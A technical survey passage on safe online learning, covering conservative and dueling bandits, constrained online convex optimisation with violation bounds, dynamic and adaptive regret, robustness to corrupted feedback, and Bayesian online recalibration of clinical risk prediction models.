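A company that has used the baseline for years may know its average reward well. When that average is uncertain, Wu et al. and Kazerouni et al. compare a low estimate of the learner's total reward with a high estimate of the baseline's. Regret stays of the same order in T in both cases.

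This comparison can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a new option is identical to the baseline, their shared reward lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and α is 0.05. Estimating the two separately pairs the option's lowest value with the baseline's highest, which gives 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.7 = −0.165, so a learner with no allowance rejects the option. But taking it would add 5 per cent of the shared reward to the allowance, or at least 0.025. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by estimating the difference directly. An extended version also re-evaluates earlier choices as more data arrive.

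In Cheng's simulation, the learner started with 20 past observations and then played 200 rounds, each with 32 new options. The table shows the share of rounds in which the learner had to take the baseline.

| Method | Past data on varied options | Past data on the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Direct estimate of the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Direct estimate with re-evaluation | 0.5% | 12.1% |

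A company that has used only one system is closer to the last column. The rewards in the simulation were linear and did not drift, and the learner knew the noise level, so the problem could be harder with real data.

Cheng also lets the developer set a reserve, a fixed amount that the learner may lose on top of the share α. At μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a reserve of 4.5 allows ten trials that earn nothing, so the learner can explore from the first round.

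### Comparisons instead of ratings

Users often find it easier to compare two answers than to rate one, and developers use such comparisons to fine-tune language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that CLUCB's test can fail with this feedback. Comparisons reveal how much better one answer is than another, but not how good either is. The learner's low estimate of its own total reward may therefore never become accurate enough for the test to permit exploration, and its regret can grow linearly even if it is given the baseline's exact quality.

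The solution scores each answer by its probability of beating the best available one. The constraint applies to the total score of the better answer in each displayed pair. Any pair that includes the baseline's answer is therefore safe, and the algorithm can choose the other answer for the information it provides. Showing the baseline's answer twice would provide no information, because the choice between identical answers is random. For a linear model of quality, the regret added by the constraint again does not grow with time.

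Deb and colleagues ran 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds with α = 0.05. The unconstrained learner's average total fell to 0.839 of the baseline's and stayed below the required 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner's average never fell below 0.991, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. They tuned the width of the confidence intervals, so the safety theorem does not cover these runs. The constraint also counts only the better answer in each pair, so users could see one bad answer every time.

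## Safety constraints that are separate from the loss

Conservative bandits protect the same reward that the learner is trying to increase, but that reward may not measure the danger. For example, a chatbot's developer may want helpful answers, with no more than one answer in 1,000 disclosing private data. The developer could add a multiple of the disclosure rate to the loss, but if the multiple is fixed, a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset more disclosures. Alternatively, the developer can treat safety as a separate function g, which should stay at or below zero while the learner minimises its loss. Here, g is the disclosure rate minus 0.001.

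### Two ways to add up violations

Researchers call this problem constrained online convex optimisation. In each round, the learner chooses xₜ from a convex set, and the environment then reveals two convex functions, a loss ℓₜ and a constraint gₜ. The choice is safe if gₜ(xₜ) ≤ 0. With several constraints, gₜ can be their maximum. Because the learner chooses before seeing gₜ, it cannot guarantee safety in every round without further assumptions. Most theorems therefore bound the total violation over all rounds.

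One way to measure the total is the plain sum, g₁(x₁) + … + g_T(x_T), in which safe rounds cancel unsafe ones. The other is the sum of the positive parts,

max(0, g₁(x₁)) + … + max(0, g_T(x_T)),

in which they do not. If gₜ(xₜ) alternates between +1 and −1 for 10,000 rounds, the plain sum is 0 and the sum of positive parts is 5,000.

The plain sum suits limits on averages, such as the power consumption of a wireless device, but not limits on drug doses, because a low dose on Tuesday does not undo the harm of an excessive dose on Monday. "Cumulative constraint violation" usually means the sum of positive parts, but Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, use the term for the plain sum and call the sum of positive parts "hard constraint violation".

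Allowing violations can be useful even if g is known and never changes, because finding the nearest safe point in every round may take a lot of computation. In *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011) skip that step and let individual rounds break the constraint. To bring the plain sum of violations down to zero over the whole run, they tighten the constraint to g(x) + γ ≤ 0 for a small margin γ. The regret bound is then of order T^(3/4). If the constant factor were 1, this would be about 31,600 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a bound of √T.

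### Why the comparator must be safe in every round

Regret now needs a safe comparator. The obvious choice is the best fixed option whose violations sum to at most zero over the whole run, with slack counted as negative violation. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that when an adversary chooses the constraints, a learner cannot in general match this comparator and also meet the constraint on average.

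A budget problem called the "spend or save" dilemma shows the difficulty. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it and credits it to Immorlica and colleagues. A learner has 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000, and can spend 1 or nothing in each round. Spending 1 earns ½ in each of the first 5,000 rounds. In each remaining round, it earns 1 in a good future and nothing in a bad one.

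Spending with probability ½ in every round earns 3,750 on average in the good future. Spending in every round until the budget runs out earns 2,500 in the bad future. If the learner spends s in the first half, its shortfall is at least s/2 − 1,250 in the good future and 2,500 − s/2 in the bad one. These bounds add up to 1,250, so at least one shortfall is 625 or more, and the shortfalls grow in proportion to the length of the run. A slightly larger budget would not help much, because each extra unit spent earns at most 1.

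Mannor and colleagues prove their result with a game in which the opponent decides whether a round is easy or hard, and the learner chooses between two actions:

| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | Reward 1, g = −1 | Reward 1, g = 1 |
| Cautious action | Reward 0, g = −1 | Reward −1, g = −1 |

The opponent keeps the rounds hard until the learner has been bold in at most three-quarters of all rounds so far. This must happen eventually, because the constraint allows the learner to be bold only half the time in an endless series of hard rounds. The opponent then plays as many easy rounds as it has just played hard ones and starts again. At the end of each cycle, exactly half of all rounds have been hard, so a comparator that was always bold would have met the constraint and earned 1 per round. The learner was bold in at most seven-eighths of the rounds, so it earned at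 most 7/8 per round. The most a learner can guarantee in this game is 1 − q per round, where q is the share of hard rounds. When q is ½, that is half of what the comparator earns.

Later papers therefore require the comparator u to satisfy gₜ(u) ≤ 0 in every round, and assume that such a u exists. This makes the problem solvable because whenever the learner violates the constraint, it does worse on it than u, and a regret-minimising algorithm can correct for that.

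Requiring the comparator to be safe in every round can make it much weaker. Suppose the learner chooses x between 0 and 1 and its loss is 1 − x. The constraint is x ≤ 0.9 in every round except one, when it is x ≤ 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the best fixed choice that is always safe is 0.1, with a total loss of 9,000. A learner that always chooses 0.1 therefore has zero regret, even though choosing 0.9 every time would have a loss of only 1,000, with a single violation of 0.8.

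*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise in which the comparator must meet the constraint over every window of K rounds. According to Braverman and colleagues, this method can keep both regret and constraint violation to order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where T is the total number of rounds. For windows of 1,000 rounds in a run of a million, each bound is 100,000, or 0.1 per round, if the constant is 1.

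### A weight that grows with each violation

Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by adding the constraint to the loss with a weight that increases after every violation. L (the gradient limit) and D (the diameter of the set of choices) are as in the bound for online gradient descent, except that L now covers the constraints too. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

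1. Replace gₜ by its positive part, and divide it and the loss by 2LD. Call the results g̃ₜ and ℓ̃ₜ.
2. Add g̃ₜ(xₜ) to the running total of violations, Qₜ.
3. Form the combined loss ℓ̃ₜ(x) + wₜg̃ₜ(x), where wₜ = λ exp(λQₜ) and λ = 1/(2√T).
4. Update xₜ by a gradient step on the combined loss. The step uses AdaGrad, a form of online gradient descent that sets its learning rate from the size of the gradients so far.

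For 10,000 rounds, λ is 0.005. The weight starts at this value and reaches 1 only when the scaled violations total about 1,060, so early violations have little effect on the updates.

The proof combines regret and violation in a single inequality. Because the exponential function is convex,

exp(λQₜ) − exp(λQₜ₋₁) ≤ wₜg̃ₜ(xₜ).

A comparator u that is safe in every round has g̃ₜ(u) = 0, so its combined loss is just ℓ̃ₜ(u). Adding the learner's excess loss to both sides and summing over the first t rounds gives

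exp(λQₜ) − 1 + Regretₜ(u) ≤ regret on the combined losses.

AdaGrad keeps the right-hand side to at most √t + wₜ√t. Since λ√t is at most ½, the term wₜ√t is at most ½ exp(λQₜ). Moving it to the left leaves

½ exp(λQₜ) + Regretₜ(u) ≤ √t + 1.

The exponential is positive, so the scaled regret is less than √t + 1. To limit the violation, note that the scaled losses of two choices differ by at most ½, so the regret cannot fall below −t/2. The exponential therefore cannot be much larger than t, which means that Qₜ can be at most roughly (ln t)/λ, or 2√T ln t. In the original units, the theorem states that

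regret after t rounds ≤ 2LD(√t + 1),

total violation after T rounds ≤ 4LD√T ln(2 + 4T).

If 2LD = 1, these limits are about 1,000 and 30,400 for a million rounds. The second limit is about 30 times √T, but it is still well below 500,000, the largest total violation possible at ½ per round. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, a variant of the algorithm reduces regret to order log T, but violation is still of order √T log T.

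Sinha and Vaze tested the algorithm on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The loss measured errors on legitimate transactions, and the constraint measured errors on fraudulent ones. A small neural network trained this way in a single pass through the data reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92. This area measures how well a model separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The result shows that the method can work on an unbalanced dataset, but the theorem does not cover the experiment because the network's loss is not convex.

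### Smaller violations under extra conditions

The algorithm needs to know T in advance, and its bound on violation is of order √T even early in the run. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) removes both problems by letting λ shrink over time. After every round t, regret is of order √t, and violation is of order √t apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors are large enough that, with the constants in the proof, the bound on violation falls below the largest possible violation only after about four million rounds.

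Sinha and Vaze also prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which both regret and violation are at least of order √T. Their proof uses a problem with at least as many dimensions as rounds. With fewer dimensions, violation can be much smaller.

One algorithm that achieves this, from a 2025 paper by Vaze and Sinha, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then projects the result onto Sₜ, the set of choices that satisfy every constraint revealed so far. Its regret is of order √T. If the choices lie on a line, Sₜ is an interval. A violation occurs when a new constraint cuts off the part of the interval that contains the learner's choice, and the violation is at most L times the length removed. These lengths add up to at most D, so the total violation is at most LD, however long the run.

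Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, show that in two dimensions the projection algorithm's total violation is at most 4LD × T^(1/3). With 2LD = 1, this is 200 over a million rounds. Many researchers had believed that violation of order √T was unavoidable in two dimensions. The bound holds because a new constraint that causes a violation must cut a piece off Sₜ₋₁. A wide cut removes a lot of area and a narrow one shortens the perimeter, and both are finite.

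They conjectured that the true limit in two dimensions was a constant, but their later paper, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), rules this out. It constructs a series of points on shrinking concentric spheres. The losses move the learner to one of the points, and a new constraint then cuts off a thin cap around it. The learner moves back into the safe set, and the cycle repeats with the next point. In d dimensions, this produces a total violation of at least order T^((d−1)/(2d)).

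The table compares this lower bound with the best upper bounds for the projection algorithm. The numbers are for a million rounds, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Dimensions | Worst-case violation is at least | Worst-case violation is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(1/4), or 32 | T^(1/3), or 100 |
| 3 | T^(1/3), or 100 | √T, or 1,000 |
| 10 | T^0.45, or 501 | √T, or 1,000 |

The √T upper bound holds in any number of dimensions, and Balasundaram and colleagues attribute it to a 2026 paper by Sarkar and Sinha. The lower bound applies only to gradient descent with projection, so a different algorithm might have smaller violations. The projection can also be difficult, because the learner has to store every past constraint and find the nearest point that satisfies them all.

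An algorithm can also reduce violation by accepting more regret. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for loss and constraint functions whose gradients change smoothly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is of order √(MT) + T^β and its violation is of order M × T^(1−β), where M measures how quickly the gradients can change and the developer chooses β. With M = 1, β = ¾ and constant factors of 1, regret would be about 32,600 and violation about 32 after a million rounds.

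A stronger comparator is possible when the constraints are independent draws from one distribution. Yu and colleagues require the comparator to be safe only on average over that distribution, so a few unusual rounds cannot exclude it. Earlier methods for this setting relied on Slater's condition, which requires some choice to satisfy the constraint by a margin ε, meaning that its expected value of g is at most −ε. Their violation bounds were proportional to √T/ε, so a margin of 0.001 multiplied √T by a thousand. The new algorithm doesn't need this condition and achieves regret of order √T and violation of order √T log T. But violation here is the plain sum, so the learner can still be unsafe in many rounds if it is safe by a wide enough margin in others.

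### When the violations can happen

If the limit on total violation over T rounds were exactly √T, a run of a million rounds could have 1,000 units of violation, an average of 0.001 per round. As with a regret bound, the limit allows these to occur at any point in the run. There could be a violation of 0.001 in every round, or a thousand consecutive violations of 1, each of which might be a patient's overdose or a leaked medical record.

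Sinha and Vaze's theorem is weakest at the start of a run. With 2LD = 1 and a planned run of a million rounds, its proof does not rule out the largest possible violation in each of the first 40,000 rounds.

### Methods that allow no violation

The learner needs to know something about gₜ before it chooses to rule out all violations. Without a known safe starting point, even its first choice could be unsafe. If the constraint could change by any amount between rounds, the adversary could make any choice the learner made next unsafe.

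Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, assume that the learner knows a safe starting point and that g changes by at most δ between rounds, whatever the choice x. They also assume that in every round some choice is safe by at least a fixed margin. Their simplest algorithm minimises the previous round's loss subject to a tightened version of the previous round's constraint:

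gₜ₋₁(x) + δ ≤ 0.

Any x with gₜ₋₁(x) + δ ≤ 0 is safe in round t, because gₜ(x) ≤ gₜ₋₁(x) + δ. For example, if the constraint is x ≤ 0.80 today and the limit can move by at most 0.01 overnight, the learner chooses an x of at most 0.79 tomorrow. Another version of the algorithm needs less computation because it avoids solving a constrained problem in every round.

The comparator here is the best safe choice in each round separately, since no single choice may stay safe as the constraint moves. For strongly convex losses, regret is of order

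√((V_f + V_g)T),

where V_f limits the total change in the loss functions over the run and V_g = δT does the same for the constraints. If the losses never change and the constant factor is 1, this comes to about √δ per round, or 0.1 for δ = 0.01. Average regret therefore tends to zero only if δ is smaller for longer runs. Hamoud and colleagues also prove sublinear regret for losses that are merely convex.

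Kolev and colleagues (2023) allow violations but limit their size in round t to order 1/√t, provided that the constraint changes by at most order 1/t. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2024) achieve zero violation for strongly convex constraints if every choice that is safe in one round stays safe in later rounds.

The constraint may also be unknown, so the learner must estimate it while staying safe. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) combine an algorithm that estimates the constraint with one that minimises the loss, and adjust the resulting choice to keep it safe despite the remaining uncertainty. With high probability, the learner satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret is of order √T when the constraint is linear. For other constraints, regret also depends on how hard it is to learn without taking unsafe actions, and they prove that this dependence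 is unavoidable.

The chatbot's developer would face a similar problem, because the method of Hamoud and colleagues requires the exact function gₜ₋₁. If the true disclosure rate is 0.001, an estimate from 10,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.0003. Allowing for two standard errors would reduce the permitted rate from 0.001 to about 0.0004, before subtracting δ. The estimate also applies only to the version that produced those answers, but the developer needs the disclosure rate of the version the method is about to choose.

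## How fast to learn when the data change

An estimate made from 10,000 past answers also goes out of date as users start to ask for different things, and so does the model. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a hospital calculator that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will survive for 28 days. Its predicted risks drifted from the actual ones during the pandemic. After every 500 new patients, the developers checked the latest 2,000 and adjusted the calculator if the average gap between predicted and actual risk exceeded 0.03. The gap ended up about 0.1 smaller than without updates.

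A window of 20 patients would have reacted sooner, but mostly to chance variation. If 80 per cent of patients survive, the survival rate among 20 patients has a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.009 among 2,000. Faster learning therefore reduces the harm from an outdated model but can cause harm by following noise or corrupted data.

### Drift, noise and bad data

Suppose a learner tracks a value that rises by 0.01 every round. It sees only noisy observations yₜ, whose noise has a variance of 1, and it updates its estimate mₜ by

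mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + η(yₜ − mₜ).

This is online gradient descent on half the squared error. Each update closes a share η of the average gap between the estimate and the true value, and the drift then adds 0.01. The gap settles where the two are equal, at 0.01/η. Each update also adds new noise with variance η² and multiplies the old noise by 1 − η, so the variance V of the estimate settles where

V = (1 − η)²V + η², or V = η/(2 − η).

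The expected squared error is therefore (0.01/η)² + η/(2 − η). The table also shows how far the estimate moves if a faulty sensor or a group of malicious users makes ten observations in a row 5 too high. This shift is 5(1 − (1 − η)¹⁰).

| η | Squared error from lag | Squared error from noise | Total | Shift caused by ten bad observations | Rounds until half the shift is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
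| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69 |
| 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 5.0 | 1 |

A frozen estimate that started out correct would have a squared error of 1 after 100 rounds and of 100 after 1,000 rounds. The best learning rate is about 0.07, but only for this amount of drift. If the value rose by 0.001 per round, the best rate would be about 0.016, with a squared error of 0.012. Keeping the rate at 0.07 would triple that error.

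The best rate for drift and noise also leaves the learner exposed to bad data, since a shift of 2.6 raises the squared error about a hundredfold. The learner can limit the effect of each observation by treating any error larger than 2 as 2, so that the ten bad observations move it by at most 1.4. But if the true value jumps by 5, the learner then needs about 31 rounds instead of 23 to get within 1 of it, ignoring noise. A real jump and ten bad observations can look identical during the first ten rounds, so no rule can respond well to both.

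### Regret against a moving comparator

Ordinary regret barely reflects the errors that drift causes. In this example, follow the leader guesses the average of all past observations. After 1,000 rounds that average is about 5 too low, which gives a squared error of about 25. Yet follow the leader's expected regret over the whole run is only about 21, or 0.02 per round, because the best fixed guess does almost as badly.

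Dynamic regret lets the comparator change from round to round:

Regret(u₁, …, u_T) = [ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − [ℓ₁(u₁) + … + ℓ_T(u_T)].

Dynamic regret against the true value in each round is about 8,350 for follow-the-leader and about 57 for the estimate with η = 0.07.

No learner can have low dynamic regret against every sequence. In the earlier coin game on [−1, 1], a comparator that picks the better end after seeing each flip has a total loss of −10,000 over 10,000 rounds, while the learner's expected loss is zero. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on the path length P, the total distance the comparator moves.

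The earlier proof for online gradient descent needs only one change. It tracks the squared distance between the learner and the comparator. When the comparator moves by a distance s, the squared distance rises by at most 2Ds, where D is still the diameter of the set of choices. Over the whole run, these rises add DP/η to the bound:

dynamic regret ≤ D²/2η + DP/η + ηL²T/2.

With the best learning rate for a given P, the right-hand side becomes

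L√(T(D² + 2DP)).

In *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) start from a similar bound with a larger first term. They also prove that every algorithm's worst-case dynamic regret is at least of order L√(T(D² + DP)), so a bound of this order can be improved only by a constant factor.

Once the comparator moves by about half the diameter per round on average, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret and is uninformative. The bound per round also stops improving with time if the drift never slows. On [−1, 1] with slopes of at most 1, a comparator that moves back and forth by 0.01 per round gives a bound of about 0.20 per round, whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. The average dynamic regret is guaranteed to approach zero only if the path length grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

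Losses that curve upwards, such as squared error, allow a better rate. Wang's *New Results on Universal Dynamic Regret Minimization for Learning and Control* gives a bound of order T^(1/3) × C^(2/3) for such losses, where C is the total movement summed over all coordinates. If the constant were 1, a drift of 0.01 per round would give a bound of about 0.046 per round. This is close to the running estimate's 0.057, but it too stays the same however long the drift continues.

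Many papers use the best choice in each separate round as the comparator, which Zhang and colleagues consider too pessimistic when the data are noisy. In the running example, that comparator is the latest observation. It moves by about 1.13 per round on average, although the true value moves by only 0.01, so a learner that tried to follow it would be fitting noise.

### Running several speeds at once

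The best learning rate depends on P, which nobody knows in advance. Zhang and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called Ader, which runs several copies of online gradient descent at different speeds:

1. Give each copy a learning rate twice that of the one before.
2. In each round, play the weighted average of the copies' choices.
3. When the loss function arrives, lower the weights of the copies that did worse, as Hedge does.
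4. Let every copy take its own gradient step.

Eight copies are enough for 10,000 rounds and 11 for a million, because doubling the speed from one copy to the next soon covers the useful range. One copy is always close to the right speed, and the weighting adds little to that copy's regret. The table shows the guaranteed limits on regret for 10,000 rounds on [−1, 1] with slopes of at most 1, where the largest possible regret is 20,000.

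| Path length | One copy, η = 0.02 | One copy, best η for that path | Ader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 730 |
| 20 | 2,200 | 917 | 1,680 |
| 200 | 20,200 (empty) | 2,835 | 4,546 |

Ader's regret bound is therefore between about 1.6 and 3.7 times as large as the bound for a learner that knows the drift in advance. A refined version computes only one gradient per round and shares it among the copies, but the learner still has to store every copy's parameters. The theorem again requires convex losses.

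### Regret over every interval

Another way to deal with drift is to use adaptive regret, the largest ordinary regret over any run of consecutive rounds. It is closer than ordinary regret to what people mean by "does not degrade". Low adaptive regret would rule out the earlier case in which Hedge built a lead of about 471 over the baseline and then lost it.

Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Hazan and Seshadhri, whose 2007 algorithm has an adaptive regret of order √(T log³ T) for convex losses. With a constant of 1, this is about 2,800 for 10,000 rounds, so the algorithm could still fail in every round of a 1,000-round stretch. Strongly adaptive algorithms have bounds of order √(τ log T), where τ is the length of the stretch. With the same constant, the bound for any stretch of 1,000 rounds is about 96. For stretches of fewer than ten rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and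 so guarantees nothing.

*Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) achieves both guarantees by combining learners that run on intervals of different lengths. Learners on short intervals can keep up with a comparator that moves a lot, while those on long intervals make better use of the data when it barely moves. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017) shows that adaptive regret and the total change in the loss functions together bound dynamic regret.

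### Corrupted feedback

All of these bounds assume that the learner sees the true losses. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary replace the feedback in up to k rounds with anything, and measures regret only on the unaltered rounds. The learner doesn't know which rounds were altered.

Their solution is a filter that keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far. At least one of them must be genuine, so the shortest gradient on the list cannot be longer than the longest genuine one. The filter discards any round whose gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest on the list, and online gradient descent learns from the rest. If the longest genuine gradient has length L, the regret on genuine rounds is at most

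2DL(√T + 2k + √k + 2).

For 10,000 rounds with D = 2 and L = 1, the bound is 408 without corruption, 501 with ten corrupted rounds and about 1,250 with a hundred. It keeps its usual order as long as the number of corrupted rounds, k, is at most of order √T. √T is 1 per cent of the rounds when T is 10,000, but only 0.1 per cent when T is a million.

Van Erven and colleagues prove that the growth in proportion to k is unavoidable, even if the genuine data are independent draws from one distribution. To see why, suppose that a coin flip in each of 200 rounds decides whether the feedback points left or right, and that all the feedback in one direction is false. The learner cannot know which direction that is. In at least one of the two cases, its expected total loss on the genuine rounds must exceed that of the better end of [−1, 1] by about 100.

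The filter removes only extreme values. In the running example, with k = 10 and after 1,000 ordinary rounds, it would discard only observations with an error of about 5 or more, so many of the ten bad observations would get through. Their effect would still be limited, because the learner can move only within a bounded set of choices.

Learners without such a restriction are much more fragile. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) reports an experiment in which the right answer was always 1 and the learner used a standard method that can speed up exponentially to reach distant solutions. Reversing 20 consecutive gradients out of 400 sent the learner far from the answer.

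Their remedy is to shorten any gradient longer than L and to add a penalty that discourages large parameters. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is then of order

‖u‖L(√T + k),

where ‖u‖ is the comparator's distance from the starting point. They prove a matching lower bound. At the starting point itself ‖u‖ is zero, so the regret there stays near a small constant that the developer chooses. A developer who starts from the parameters of a trusted baseline would therefore lose almost nothing to it on average, even if many gradients were corrupted. This requires convex losses, a known L and a valid upper limit on k. If L is unknown, the guarantee gets worse by an amount of order (‖u‖² + L²)k, which no longer vanishes at the baseline.

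*LEARN* (2024) combines corruption with drift, and bounds dynamic regret on the genuine rounds without knowing how many others there are.

Corruption is a particular problem under bandit feedback, because the learner has less data to check each observation against. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) studies rankings that learn from clicks, some from fake users, and judges the learner by what real users would have clicked. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), an October preprint, is motivated by click fraud and fake ratings. If an adversary changes the observed rewards by a total of C over T rounds and each option has d features, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order d√T + dC. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and a constant of 1, changes totalling 100 would double this lower bound from 1,000 to 2,000.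 An earlier algorithm for the strongest kind of adversary achieved the dC term, but its other term was √d times too large.

Feedback can also be wrong without an attacker. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) considers models that give a set of possible answers. The model widens the set after a miss, when the set leaves out the correct answer, and narrows it after a success, so that the long-run miss rate approaches a target. If the target is 10 per cent and users report only half of the misses, the reported rate will settle at 10 per cent and the true rate at 20 per cent.

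### A clinical model that revises itself

In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) apply regret bounds to clinical risk prediction. A hospital wants to update a model's predictions of disease risk as patient outcomes arrive, without doing worse than if it had left the model alone.

The model can be a black box. A small logistic regression revises the model's risk score, optionally using some patient variables or a newer model's score as well. In Bayesian logistic revision (BLR), the regression starts with a probability distribution over its coefficients, centred on the original model. Each outcome then shifts the distribution towards coefficients that predicted it well. MarBLR, a variant for drifting data, also assumes that the right coefficients may change at any time with a small fixed probability.

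The loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Feng and colleagues define two kinds of regret, both averaged over patients:

- Type I regret is the increase in loss compared with the original model. The hospital wants to keep it below a non-inferiority margin set in advance.
- Type II regret is the increase in loss compared with an oracle, the best sequence of revisions in hindsight for a given set of update times.

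Never updating gives a Type I regret of zero but a large Type II regret if the data drift.

BLR works like Hedge with a learning rate of 1 and infinitely many options. If a Bayesian learner gave the original model a starting weight of ½, its probability for the whole series of outcomes would be at least half the original's, so its total log loss could be at most ln 2, or 0.69, higher. BLR spreads its starting weight over all possible coefficients, which makes the bound slightly larger. With d coefficients, Type I regret is at most of order

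(d/T) ln(1 + T/d).

With 500 patients and the theorem's other constants set to 1, the limit is 0.011 per patient for two coefficients and 0.045 for twelve. A hospital can lower the limit by concentrating the starting distribution more tightly around the original model, but the revisions then adapt more slowly.

MarBLR's bound has an extra term that does not shrink as T grows. In the example with two coefficients, this term adds about 0.048 per patient if the assumed probability of a change is 0.01 per patient and each change can be as large as the initial uncertainty. But MarBLR has a smaller bound on Type II regret when the best coefficients change.

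The bounds hold under any kind of drift, even if the original model is poor. They assume that patient variables are limited in size, outcomes are correct, and Bayesian calculations are exact. The experiments approximated those calculations, so the theorems do not strictly cover the results below.

Feng and colleagues simulated 500 patients at a time and repeated each simulation 50 times. They set the Type I limit at 5 per cent of the original model's initial loss, or 10 per cent when the revision used ten patient variables. The comparison methods were Adam and a plain logistic revision refitted to all past outcomes. Neither had a useful guarantee. The table gives the average log loss.

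| Simulated data | Original | BLR | MarBLR | Plain refit | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift, then stable | 0.661 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.563 | 0.574 |
| Repeating cycle | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.514 |
| Gradual decay | 0.588 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.537 |
| One shift, with a reliable newer model | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.702 |
| One shift, with an unreliable newer model | 0.762 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.695 |

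Most of the improvement came from revising the model, whichever method was used. The Bayesian methods beat the plain refit by at most 0.01, so their main advantage is the guarantee. In the last row, the newer model suddenly got worse after 100 patients because it began to train on only the latest 30. All the revised predictions got worse with it, then recovered as the regression reduced the newer model's weight. With gradual decay, the revised models were also briefly worse than the original.

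Another simulation divided patients into two groups, one with 20 per cent of the population and the other with 80 per cent. Calibration error is zero when predicted risks match actual frequencies. Applying the same MarBLR revision to everyone reduced this error from 1.371 to 0.590 in the smaller group and from 0.612 to 0.176 in the larger one. Compared with that shared revision, allowing the revision to differ between groups lowered the smaller group's error to 0.498 but raised the larger group's to 0.233.

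The patient data came from 108,002 admissions to the hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2020. The task was to predict a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and 2,756 of the admissions had one. Feng and colleagues trained the original model on the first 2,500 admissions, calibrated it on the next 1,000 and then replayed the rest in order.

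| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.904 | 1.526 | 0.099 |
| BLR, adjusting the original score | 0.906 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| MarBLR, adjusting the original score | 0.907 | 0.450 | 0.079 |
| Regularly refitted model alone | 0.924 | 0.657 | 0.078 |
| BLR, combining original and refitted models | 0.924 | 0.429 | 0.071 |
| MarBLR, combining original and refitted models | 0.925 | 0.482 | 0.072 |

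COPD diagnoses became less common over the period, so the original model increasingly overestimated the risk. Adjusting its score corrected much of the overestimation but hardly changed how well the model separated patients with COPD from those without. The hospital needed a refitted model to improve that separation. Combining the two models did not separate patients better than the refitted model alone, but it improved calibration and kept a performance guarantee relative to the original. Feng and colleagues conclude that BLR, the simpler method, is good enough in most settings.

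Like other regret bounds, the guarantee covers only an average. To protect a particular group, the hospital would have to run a separate revision on that group's data. With fewer patients, that revision would take longer to reach a given margin. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, so it is too weak to be useful if the revision uses many variables.

Accurate outcome data may be the hardest condition to meet once doctors act on the predictions. A high predicted risk could lead a doctor to test for COPD and find a case that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so the model's output would change the data it learns from. Feng and colleagues suggest either waiting longer before recording outcomes, so that doctors can correct missed diagnoses, or withholding the prediction for a random group of patients. Withholding it would give cleaner data, but those patients would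 lose any benefit of the prediction.

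## Testing one update before release

The guarantee for BLR holds only for revisions that its own update rule produces. A developer who wants to retrain a whole neural network, or switch to a different one, can instead test the candidate before release. The candidate replaces the current model only if results on fresh data show that it is not worse by more than a non-inferiority margin fixed in advance. Monotone wrappers build a similar comparison into the learner, but a developer can run a release test without knowing how the candidate learned.

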